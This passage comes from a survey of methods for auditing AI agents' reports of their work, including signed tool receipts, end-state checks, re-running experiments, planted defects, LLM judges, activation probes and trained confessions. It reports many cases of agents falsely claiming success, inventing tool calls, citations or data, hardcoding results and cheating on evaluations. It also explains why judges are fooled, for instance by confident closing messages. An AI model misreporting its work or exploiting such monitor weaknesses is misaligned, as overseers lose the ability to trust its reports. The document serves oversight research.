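3. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the name of the tool, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the senders' names. It also includes a hash of the request and a hash of the output. A hash is a short code calculated from some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code.
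4. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key. The signature is another code, calculated from the receipt and the key together. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid signature.
5. The model receives the search results and the receipt's identifier. It writes its reply and labels each claim as tool output, an inference, information from an outside source, or a statement that nothing turned up. It also cites the receipt behind each claim.
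6. A separate program looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. If the model reports that it found none, the program accepts this only if the receipt records zero results. If the model never searched the mailbox, it has no receipt to cite.

Basu tested this on 1,800 sample replies in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error.

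| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The program raised false alarms on 4% of the 600 correct replies and added less than 15 milliseconds to each reply. The best of the other methods Basu tried, a classifier that looked for suspicious features in the text, detected 68% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%.

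The exact detection rates are doubtful, however, because they fail a consistency check that an auditor might apply to an agent. Each of the six types of error appeared 200 times, so its detection rate in a single test must be a multiple of 0.5%, but none of the reported rates is. Averaging over several runs or models could explain that. But because the six types were equally common, the overall rate should be the average of their rates, 87%, and Basu reports 91%.

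Basu also created the errors artificially, by altering correct replies (changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", for instance), and real errors may be less clear-cut. The stronger argument for receipts is that a model can't forge one without the key, whatever the detection rate.

In the published design, the signature covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the key facts. The harness should sign those too, because the program compares claims with them.

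### What a receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that the harness ran a particular tool on a particular request and got a particular output. This is enough to expose an invented tool call. Receipts also help an auditor check claims that an agent did something to every item in a set, because the harness issues one per call. In the forty-file review, an auditor could count the file-opening receipts and find only twenty-five.

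A receipt does not prove that the model read the output. The agent that compiled all 221 files in Smyth and colleagues' study would have had genuine receipts for compiling them, though it never opened 85 of them. A tool may also return only the first part of a long file, so a receipt would need to record which lines reached the model to support a claim that it read the whole file. Even then, the model might have missed something important in those lines, as agents in that study missed some of the planted defects.

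A receipt also doesn't prove that the agent reported the output correctly. Suppose an agent tests a baseline, which scores 81%, and a new method, which scores 74%. If the agent reports 81% for the new method, both tests have valid receipts and the number matches one of them. The program can catch this only if the receipt records which method the score belongs to and the program checks that too. Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase or faulty reasoning from correct facts could also pass.

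The tool may also return a wrong result. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe 28 incidents from agents they had built for climate and other Earth-science research. In one, a software change broke the tool that searched the scientific literature. The system recorded each failure as "no relevant documents found", and the agent answered without drawing on any literature. A signed receipt would have recorded zero results, so a claim that there were no relevant papers would have passed a check against it.

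### Citations the agent never found

References are one of the easiest things to trace, because most scientific papers have a unique identifier called a DOI. An auditor can list every DOI that appeared in the agent's search results and compare the list with the DOIs in its report.

Kuznetsov and colleagues checked the 21 DOIs cited in one literature review against the agent's search results and found that seven had never appeared there. Some also had formatting errors, which the researchers attribute to the model's memory of its training data. Their system now checks every DOI in a report against the sources the agent retrieved.

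A DOI that never appeared in the search results may still belong to a real paper from the model's training data. But the agent can't claim to have found that paper in its search, and a reader has no reason to think it consulted the paper for the review. The other 14 DOIs did appear in the results, but that doesn't show that the agent opened the papers or that they support what it wrote.

We also can't estimate from one session how often agents do this. Kuznetsov and colleagues collected incidents to illustrate what can go wrong, and they warn against calculating rates from them.

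### Following a claim back to its source

Tracing a number to a file isn't always enough, because the agent may have created the file without doing the work. Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents that, when a download failed, generated random numbers and saved them under names that suggested climate-model output. An average of those numbers could appear in a properly labelled results file, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker might well certify it, since the paper and the file would agree. To discover the problem, an auditor would have to trace the file to the program that wrote it, and then to that program's input.

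Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system that helps a reviewer follow this chain. It runs alongside an agent and turns the session into a graph, a map of items joined by links:

1. A program with fixed rules copies the transcript and divides it into individual records, such as messages, tool calls and outputs.
2. A language model groups closely related records, such as a command and its output, and then gathers these groups into phases of work, such as inspecting the data or checking the results.
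3. The model adds links that show how the pieces relate. For example, a command *uses* a data file and *produces* a table, and the table *supports* a claim in the report.
4. The reviewer starts from a claim, follows the links backwards and opens the original records along the way.

In one demonstration, an agent analysed hourly air-quality measurements and reported how pollution varied over a typical day. A reviewer could go from that finding to the table and plot behind it, then to the script that produced them, and then to the original data. The links also showed that the script had failed the first time because a software package was missing, and that the agent had repaired it and run it again. If the agent had instead made up hourly averages, the links would have ended at a script that never read the measurements.

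The second demonstration shows how the graph can clarify a vague claim. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and the tests it ran passed. It then checked how similar functions handled missing points in a network, changed its own function to match, and added another test. The agent's final message mentioned only one passing test run. A reviewer could see from the graph which test covered which behaviour, and so how much of the function the agent had tested.

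Fixed rules produce the individual records, but a language model interprets how to group and link them. The model could leave out a link or connect a claim to evidence that doesn't support it. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a guide to the records, not as proof, and let the reviewer inspect how the model built it. They demonstrated the system on two sessions and did not measure whether reviewers who use it catch more false reports than those who read the transcript.

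## The case for checking results, repeating work and planting known errors

An agent's log can be complete and accurate even though the task failed. Suppose an agent has to log in to a website. It enters the username and password, clicks the login button and sees a "Logout" link, which confirms that the login worked. Then it clicks that link. An auditor who checked the claim "I logged in" against the log would find a successful login, but the agent finished the task logged out.

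In a small experiment with a browser agent, Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, wrongly reported success in 34 of 89 attempts. For example, after logging itself out, it gave the "Login" link that had reappeared on the page as proof of success.

An auditor can avoid this problem by ignoring the agent's account and checking the result of the work. If a customer asked for a refund, for example, the auditor can check whether the money arrived. If the work leaves no result to check, the auditor can repeat some of it, or plant a known error and see whether the agent finds it.

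### Testing the end state

An end-state check works as follows:

1. Before the run, the auditor chooses a condition that should hold only if the agent succeeds, such as "the page shows a Logout link".
2. The auditor tests the condition on the starting state. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a test system that does this automatically and drops any task that would pass before the agent had done anything.
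3. The agent attempts the task without seeing the condition, so it can't aim for the condition instead of the task.
4. After the agent stops, a program tests the condition. If the result contradicts the agent's report, the auditor goes by the result.

The same browser experiment used this method on four web tasks. Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. The table shows how often each model failed but reported success.

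| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a set number of elements on a page | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Use controls that change the page | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete items until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In all, 155 runs ended with a report of success, but only 64 of them had succeeded. Nothing in the reports distinguished those 64 from the 91 false successes. Five other runs ran out of steps, and no agent reported that it had failed.

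This was a very small experiment, with simple tasks and two modest models, and one person wrote, ran and checked all of it. The pattern also did not hold in every condition. When the experimenter cut off the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, probably because the login page reappeared, which was hard to miss.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger scale. The agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or handing them from one arm to the other. Nine combinations of model and harness made 675 attempts in total. Each attempt ended when the agent declared success or failure, or ran out of time or tool calls. A hidden program then checked what had happened. The table gives the results for the three best combinations.

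| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, standard harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Agent made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Share of all success claims that were true | 95% | 73% | 73% |

These agents often admitted failure, so the silence in the browser experiment isn't typical of all agents. The agents had to judge from camera images and the robot's own feedback whether an object was in the right place, so some of their false claims may have been honest mistakes. The end-state check catches a false claim whether or not it was an honest mistake.

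Developers can also build such checks into an agent's workflow. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks without a verified result for any of them. The unverified claims stopped only when the system required verification before accepting a task as complete. The presence of someone who can check the work may also reduce false claims of success. Advani found that false successes made up 3% of failures in tasks where a simulated user could verify the agent's actions, compared with 45% and 47% in the other two kinds of task.

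### What a correct end state leaves out

An end-state check is only as reliable as its success condition. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a condition that accepts every state a successful agent could produce and is too complex to meet with a trivial change. If a customer could be refunded to a card or in store credit, checking only the card would wrongly fail some honest agents.

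The program also has to check the actual state of whatever the agent was supposed to change. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks, grades a change to a record by the request the agent sent and never reads the record afterwards. An agent could therefore pass even if the system failed to save the change.

A correct end state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" when the agent produces the right result but breaks a rule on the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a perfect score for the outcome. The model had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them.

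Checking the final result is not enough when the report also describes the procedure. Suppose an agent writes that it confirmed a customer's details and then changed the booking. The auditor can see in the database that the booking changed, but needs the transcript to find out whether the agent confirmed the details first.

### Running the experiment again

For a scientific result, the closest thing to an end-state check is re-performance, in which an auditor repeats the experiment and compares the numbers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built a system called ReAgent that does this for research written by agents:

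1. ReAgent lists the report's claims, with the data, settings and result that belong to each.
2. It finds the code that should carry out each claim and compares it with the method in the report.
3. For claims that depend on an experiment, it plans a run and notes the expected result.
4. A second agent installs the software, obtains the data and runs the code. It may repair a file path, for example, but it may not change the method.
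5. ReAgent labels the result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories (collections of code, results and reports) from an automated research system called AutoSOTA. They could audit only 96. Of the others, 79 lacked the necessary data or trained model, ten had no source code and three had no report.

| Of the 96 repositories | Code matched the described method | Code did not match | Total |
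|---|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Reported numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

In eight repositories, rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers, but the code did not match what the report described. An auditor who only reran the code would have approved all eight. A number can reproduce even if the agent never used the method it described. For example, a program that just prints "0.91" gives the same result every time an auditor runs it. Shen and colleagues found one repository with results written into the code like this. In another, the agent reported that a new technique reduced an error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique.

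Treating the 63 repositories that didn't reproduce as fabricated would be equally wrong. The reported image-quality score for one was 32.24, and ReAgent got only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final stage and labelled the result as blocked. Research by people often fails to reproduce too. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to repeat 18 published studies of language models, in which none of the studies with runnable code fully reproduced.

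The auditor can make mistakes too. ReAgent's published scores for comparing code with reports imply that it caught 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 consistent ones, so about 41% of its flags were wrong. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which the researchers tried as an alternative, simplified one experiment to save computing power and concluded that it couldn't verify the result, although the full run gave exactly the reported score.

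Agents can make their work much easier to repeat. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents supplied a single script that reproduced every result. The researchers also read all the code and found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

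### How survey organisations catch invented interviews

Survey organisations have used a form of re-performance for decades. An interviewer who works alone can fill in questionnaires at home with invented answers, so the organisation contacts some respondents again to ask whether the interview took place.

*Fraud in a population-based study of headache* (Ahmed, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes a door-to-door survey in Pakistan. The researchers checked the interviewers' work by visiting each location at short notice, picking questionnaires at random and going to the addresses with the interviewers. In the city of Multan, they could find only one of the addresses they had picked. The Multan data were also implausible, with migraine in 51% of respondents and more than twice as many men as women.

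The researchers discarded about 840 interviews and repeated the survey in the same area with new interviewers, whom they paid only after verifying their work. This time they checked 80 households, and all confirmed the visit. Migraine prevalence in the new data was 25%.

Re-contact is less efficient when fraud is rare. *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program* (Li, Brick and colleagues, 2011) studied the Current Population Survey, the source of official US employment figures. From January 2004 to June 2006, the Census Bureau re-interviewed a random sample of 44,777 households. It found 319 suspicious cases but confirmed only 41 as falsified, about one per 1,100 re-interviews. Supervisors cleared 139 others for reasons such as a respondent's mistake or an honest error by the interviewer, and the remaining 139 were unresolved.

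Li and colleagues estimated that the Bureau could catch 1.4 to 2.1 times as many false interviews with the same number of checks by using details such as interview length to choose which ones to check. They recommended drawing 75% of the sample from the most suspicious fifth of interviews and 25% from the rest. An auditor of agents could do the same, using weak signs such as a surprisingly short running time to choose most of the claims to check. The quarter drawn from less suspicious claims would show whether those signs were useful and help the auditor estimate the base rate.

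Re-contact also depends on reaching someone independent of the interviewer. Finn and Ranchhod (2017), in *Genuine Fakes*, found fabrication in about 7% of a large South African survey's sample, early enough for the interviews to be repeated. But the World Bank's *When bad people do good surveys* repeats their example of an interviewer who had arranged for her sister-in-law to answer the verification calls. An agent that supplied both a result and the only program for checking it would create a similar problem.

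### How many claims to check

An auditor who can't repeat everything can choose claims at random. If a share p of a large number of claims is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of the claims are false, each check has a 90% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that all 20 checks land on true claims is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the auditor has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false claim.

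| Share of claims that are false | 5 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 299 |

Random checks are good at exposing an agent that often invents results, but poor at finding a single false claim. If one claim in a report of 100 is false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 20% chance of finding it, even if it is the report's main conclusion. It therefore makes sense to check the main conclusions every time and sample only from the rest.

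Even if all 20 sampled claims hold up, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of all the claims are false.

The figures in the table assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one false claim in the 10% example falls from 88% to 81%. The auditor should choose the sample after receiving the report, so that the agent can't do only the work it knows the auditor will check.

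### Planting known errors

Repeating a review takes a lot of work because the auditor has to read the files again. Testing the agent with a planted defect takes less work, and the auditor knows where the defect is and therefore what the agent had to read to find it.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects such as a billing service that stored full card numbers and a backup job that reported success when it failed. Before the main tests, they checked that a model given only the relevant files could find each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. When the evidence was spread over several files, they also checked that the model missed the defect if any of those files was absent. Without these checks, an agent might miss a defect because it was too obscure, or report it after a lucky guess.

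We can use the reporting rates from those reviews (83.2% when the agent had read the evidence, 1.8% when it hadn't) to calculate how much one defect should change an auditor's mind. The auditor starts with the odds that the agent read the relevant lines and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

- If the agent reports the defect, the ratio is 0.832 ÷ 0.018 = 46.
- If the agent misses it, the ratio is (1 − 0.832) ÷ (1 − 0.018) = 0.17, or about one sixth.

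| Chance that the agent read the lines, before the test | After it reports the defect | After it misses the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 4% |
| 50% | 98% | 15% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 61% |

An agent that reports the defect has given strong evidence that it read the lines, but missing the defect is weaker evidence that it didn't. An auditor who was 90% sure beforehand that the agent had read the lines should still think, after a miss, that it more likely than not did.

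Smyth and colleagues studied why agents miss defects they have read. When they gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model had received the file but seemed to describe the proof it expected to find.

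Whether an agent finds a planted defect is evidence only about the lines that contain it. An agent might find a stored card number by searching for the word "card", without opening most of the other files. To see how well planted defects measure a whole review, suppose an auditor plants one in each of four files chosen at random from 221, and the average rates above apply to each defect independently.

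| Files the agent read | Chance that it reports all four | Chance that it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 221 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 175 | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | Under 0.001% | 92% |

The test easily distinguishes an agent that read everything from one that read a single file, but it is poor at detecting an agent that skipped 46 files, as Claude Opus 5 did in one run. A complete review is only about 2.5 times as likely as that one to find all four defects, and even an agent that read every file would miss at least one about half the time. Tool calls are much better evidence of whether an agent read every file.

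The rates are averages over different tasks and models, and some defects are much harder to spot than others. An auditor should therefore measure how often the agent finds similar defects in files it is known to have read. Planting defects in a copy of the files is safer, since a forgotten one could end up in the finished product.

### Work that is hard to check afterwards

Cost limits all of these methods except the simplest end-state checks. Repeating a week-long experiment takes another week of computing, which may be more than the result is worth. Survey organisations keep the cost down by asking only a few questions again. Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs many field surveys for research, recommends re-contacting about 10% of respondents in most surveys, within three days, and keeping telephone checks to ten minutes. An auditor of agents could rerun one of an experiment's ten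 repetitions, or test a trained model without retraining it.

Organizations may not carry out the checks they plan. The Department of Commerce's Office of Inspector General, which oversees the Census Bureau, found that the Bureau had missed its re-interview targets on some surveys and had not investigated discrepancies for possible falsification.

Some work can't be repeated. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, or a customer may have closed an account. The company that hosted Llama-3.3-70B for the browser experiment withdrew the model partway through, so nobody can rerun those login tests on the same service. The rate of false success in those tests also varied from 10% to 60% between sessions with the same code, so an auditor who repeated them and got 10% could not have concluded that a reported 60% was invented.

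The hardest claims to check are about actions that change nothing, such as "I searched the mailbox and found no complaints". If an auditor repeats the search and finds a complaint, the agent's conclusion was wrong. If the auditor also finds nothing, the conclusion was right, but the agent may still have made up the search.

An auditor can test a claim that a search found nothing by planting an item for the agent to find. If the auditor adds one complaint to a copy of the mailbox, an agent that searches properly should report it, and the auditor will know at once that "found no complaints" is false. This works only for collections the auditor controls. Nobody can plant a paper in the published scientific literature, so the auditor has to check a claim about the literature against the record of the agent's searches.

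## The case for letting models judge the agent's account

Agents produce far too many reports and transcripts for people to read them all and decide which ones need a closer check. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, it produces thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI used a model to monitor tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 runs triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review.

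The argument for LLM judges is that they can do this first reading and leave people to check what the judges flag. They can also assess claims in ordinary language, such as "I reviewed every file", which a test of the report's arithmetic can't. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a system in which three models read each transcript for signs of cheating and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

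Science has a similar division of labour. Peer reviewers read a paper before anyone repeats the experiment, and they usually see only the researchers' own account. If someone raises a concern, investigators examine the laboratory's records and can ask for the raw data. An LLM judge can be in either position, depending on whether the auditor gives it only the agent's account or the underlying records as well.

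### Customer-service agents that claimed success

Advani measured how often agents falsely claimed success in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models. After each run, a program compared the final database with the one the task required. A failed run counted as a false success if another program found a claim of completion in the agent's closing message, such as "has been processed", and no admission of failure, such as "I cannot". A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the program's label for 91.5% of them.

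| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

About one failed run in five fit neither category, so the true number of false successes could be higher. The false-success rate varied between models, from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model wrote long reasoning before it answered, but often used it to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

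The 3% rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer could check the agent's work. But telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, and its tasks also differed in other ways, so Advani doesn't treat the rate as proof that having a second party check the work reduces false success.

The second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents record their own success or failure. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success". The count excludes runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. The agents used models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

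### Why the judges missed false successes

Advani asked five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) to judge a sample of the customer-service runs, including about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best in every condition, but never far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.58 |
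| The transcript and a checklist of things to verify | 0.58 |
| The transcript, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.59 |
| Only the user's requests and the tool records | 0.61 |
| The transcript and the task's official requirements | 0.63 |
| The transcript without the agent's closing message | 0.64 |

With only about 200 runs behind each score, the differences between rows could be due to chance.

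Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing as evidence that the agent finished. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. That gap alone doesn't prove the explanation, because an admission of failure is good evidence that a judge should take into account. In a better test, GPT-4o rewrote honest admissions as confident claims without changing the agent's actions, and two judges each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

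Confident wording can't be the whole problem, though, because the best judge still scored only 0.64 without the closing message. Even with the official requirements, which listed the expected actions, it often missed that the agent hadn't done what the task required.

Advani also reports that no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.54 on the AppWorld runs, but this result isn't evidence against judges. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and all 200 runs in the sample had failed. The agent had recorded "success" in half of the runs and "fail" in the other half. The AUROC measured how well the judges' answers separated those two groups, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

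### Classifiers that count words and tool calls

Much simpler programs did better on the customer-service runs. Advani's classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a transcript, giving less weight to those that appear in most runs. They then learn from labelled examples which of these tend to accompany false success. On tasks that were not in the training data, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 and another 0.85. The classifiers take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for an LLM judge.

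Phrases such as "has been" and "successfully" were among the classifier's most useful clues. This is partly circular, because Advani had used similar phrases to define false success. But the transcripts must contain other clues, because hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases hardly changed the classifier's score, and the classifier also did well when it was given everything except the closing message.

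Suppose that 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes and an auditor's staff have time to check 100. Choosing runs at random would find about seven false successes. In Advani's test, the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, which would be about 50 here. The 72% figure is higher than we would expect from an AUROC of 0.83, so it probably comes from an easier test in which the classifier had been trained on other runs of the same tasks. We roughly estimate that it would find about 30 on new tasks.

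Advani reports that when the best judge flagged 10% of runs, it found only 13% of false successes, but 58% of its flags were right, compared with 50% for the classifier. These figures aren't comparable, because false successes made up nearly half of the judge's test and only 7% of the classifier's. At a base rate of 7%, perhaps 10 to 15 of every 100 runs the judge flagged would be false successes.

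The AppWorld classifier used only the sequence of tool calls, such as looking up a shopping cart and then placing an order. On new tasks, it separated failed runs that the agent had marked "success" from failed runs that the agent had marked "fail" with an AUROC of 0.95. That is less useful to an auditor, who can make the same distinction by reading the status. The auditor needs to know which of the runs marked "success" really succeeded, and Advani didn't test the classifier on that.

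A classifier also needs labelled examples from each new setting to work well. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of at most 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. An auditor would need to find those examples another way, such as by checking the end state. Agents might also later learn to avoid the patterns the classifier detects.

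### Reading the agent's internal activations

A language model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, before it writes each word. In *MCAIR*, Xu and colleagues test whether these numbers can show that an agent is about to report work it didn't complete. They train a small classifier, called a probe, as follows:

1. They run an agent on tasks it can complete and on tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken file reader. The tasks with obstacles come from Guo and colleagues.
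2. They read the reports from the obstacle tasks and label each one as honest or as a false claim of completion. Completed tasks count as honest.
3. At each step of a run, they record the activations from one layer of the model just before it starts writing.
4. They join three lists of activations into one long list, z. The first list comes from the first step, when the model has just received the task. The second is an average over the last two or three steps before the report, with later steps counting more. The third comes from the step in which the model writes the report.
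5. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each number in z a weight and turns the total into a probability that the report is false:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where w is the list of weights, w·z is the weighted total and b is a constant.

Xu and colleagues did this for three small open models, using 3,210 runs, 940 of which ended in a false report. They then compared each probe with two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on tasks they had kept out of the training data.

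| Agent | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best judge | F1, probe | F1, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The probe can also flag a likely false report before the agent finishes, because its risk score was already higher during runs that ended in one. When the score passed 0.5, the researchers had the system tell the agent to review its evidence and correct its account. With a neutral prompt, this reduced false reports from 74% to 16% of runs for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 19% for Gemma3-12B.

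The comparison somewhat favours the probe because, unlike the judges, it was trained on labelled runs of similar tasks. The mix of tasks may also have helped it. Every false report came from a task with an obstacle, while many of the honest ones came from tasks without one. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting that something had gone wrong, even if it couldn't predict whether the agent would admit it. Testing the probe only on runs with obstacles would show how much the mix of tasks affected its score.

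The larger limitation is that the auditor needs access to the model's activations. The model's developer has this access, as does anyone running an open model, but a company that uses a proprietary model over the internet does not. Each model also needs its own probe, trained on labelled examples of that model's reports.

### When people checked the judges' flags

An auditor who acts on an LLM judge's flags needs to know how many are right. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) compared three systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Four LLM judges looked for problems in the papers, with access to the code, result files and experiment logs. Three people then examined 270 of the flags, 90 for each system, and upheld 203 (about 75%).

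| What the judges flagged | Flags checked | Upheld | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that differed from the actual work | 102 | 92 | 90% |
| Faked experimental results | 85 | 64 | 75% |
| Mathematical errors | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect citations | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| All | 270 | 203 | 75% |

A precision of 75% makes the flags worth reading, but about one in four accusations of faked results was wrong. Given the sample, the true precision for faked results could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 83%. A fourth person re-examined 90 of the flags and agreed with the original verdict on 69.

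The check can't show how many faked results the judges missed, because nobody examined the claims they hadn't flagged. They probably missed many, since Woo and colleagues cite a test in which even the best models found fewer than half of the real discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. Judges can also approve a number that belongs to another experiment, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked it to trace results.

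### Asking the agent to confess

The agent itself may be able to report that it skipped part of the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the first model can admit to cheating without losing the reward it gained that way.

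In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted it hadn't met the requirement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might confess even to a judge it could fool. Suppose a false confession has a 50% chance of getting past the judge. The model then does best by telling the truth if an honest confession has more than a 50% chance of earning the reward. An honest confession should often have the better chance, because a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, and the judge only has to verify that.

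OpenAI tested this by training both a model's answers and its confessions with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

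According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This seriously limits how useful confessions are to an auditor, since some false reports come from an agent's own undetected mistakes. Claude Fable 5 wrongly reported that all 41 of its runs had finished, because its checking program had left out four tests. It might have said the same in a confession. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the rules it considers but not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

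Questioning an agent without this training seems much less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which a monitoring model looked for actions outside the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least sometimes. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

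Reporting work that never happened differs from cheating on a test, but an agent questioned about either may answer based on a different reading of the rules. Asking about a specific action, such as "Did you open file 31?", should at least leave less room for this than asking "Did you do anything wrong?". The auditor can also compare the answer with the tool calls.

### What the judge gets to see

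The results above come from different tasks and judges, so comparing their scores wouldn't show how much the evidence mattered. A fairer approach is to compare the same judge's results with less and with more evidence. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 516 agent runs involving web searches, files, databases and office software. In one condition, the judge only read the record of the run. In the other, it could also use tools to investigate, for example by querying the database or opening the document the agent had edited.

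| Study | Judge | Extra evidence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Logs and code, in addition to the paper | 51% correct | 74% correct |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Tools for investigating the result | F1 of 0.59 | F1 of 0.72 |
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tools for investigating the result | F1 of 0.64 | F1 of 0.77 |
| Xu and colleagues, *MCAIR* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Full transcript, in addition to the report and files | AUROC of 0.78 | AUROC of 0.83 |
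| Xu and colleagues, *MCAIR* | GPT-4o-mini | Full transcript, in addition to the report and files | AUROC of 0.79 | AUROC of 0.77 |
| Advani | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Official requirements, in addition to the transcript | AUROC of 0.58 | AUROC of 0.63 |

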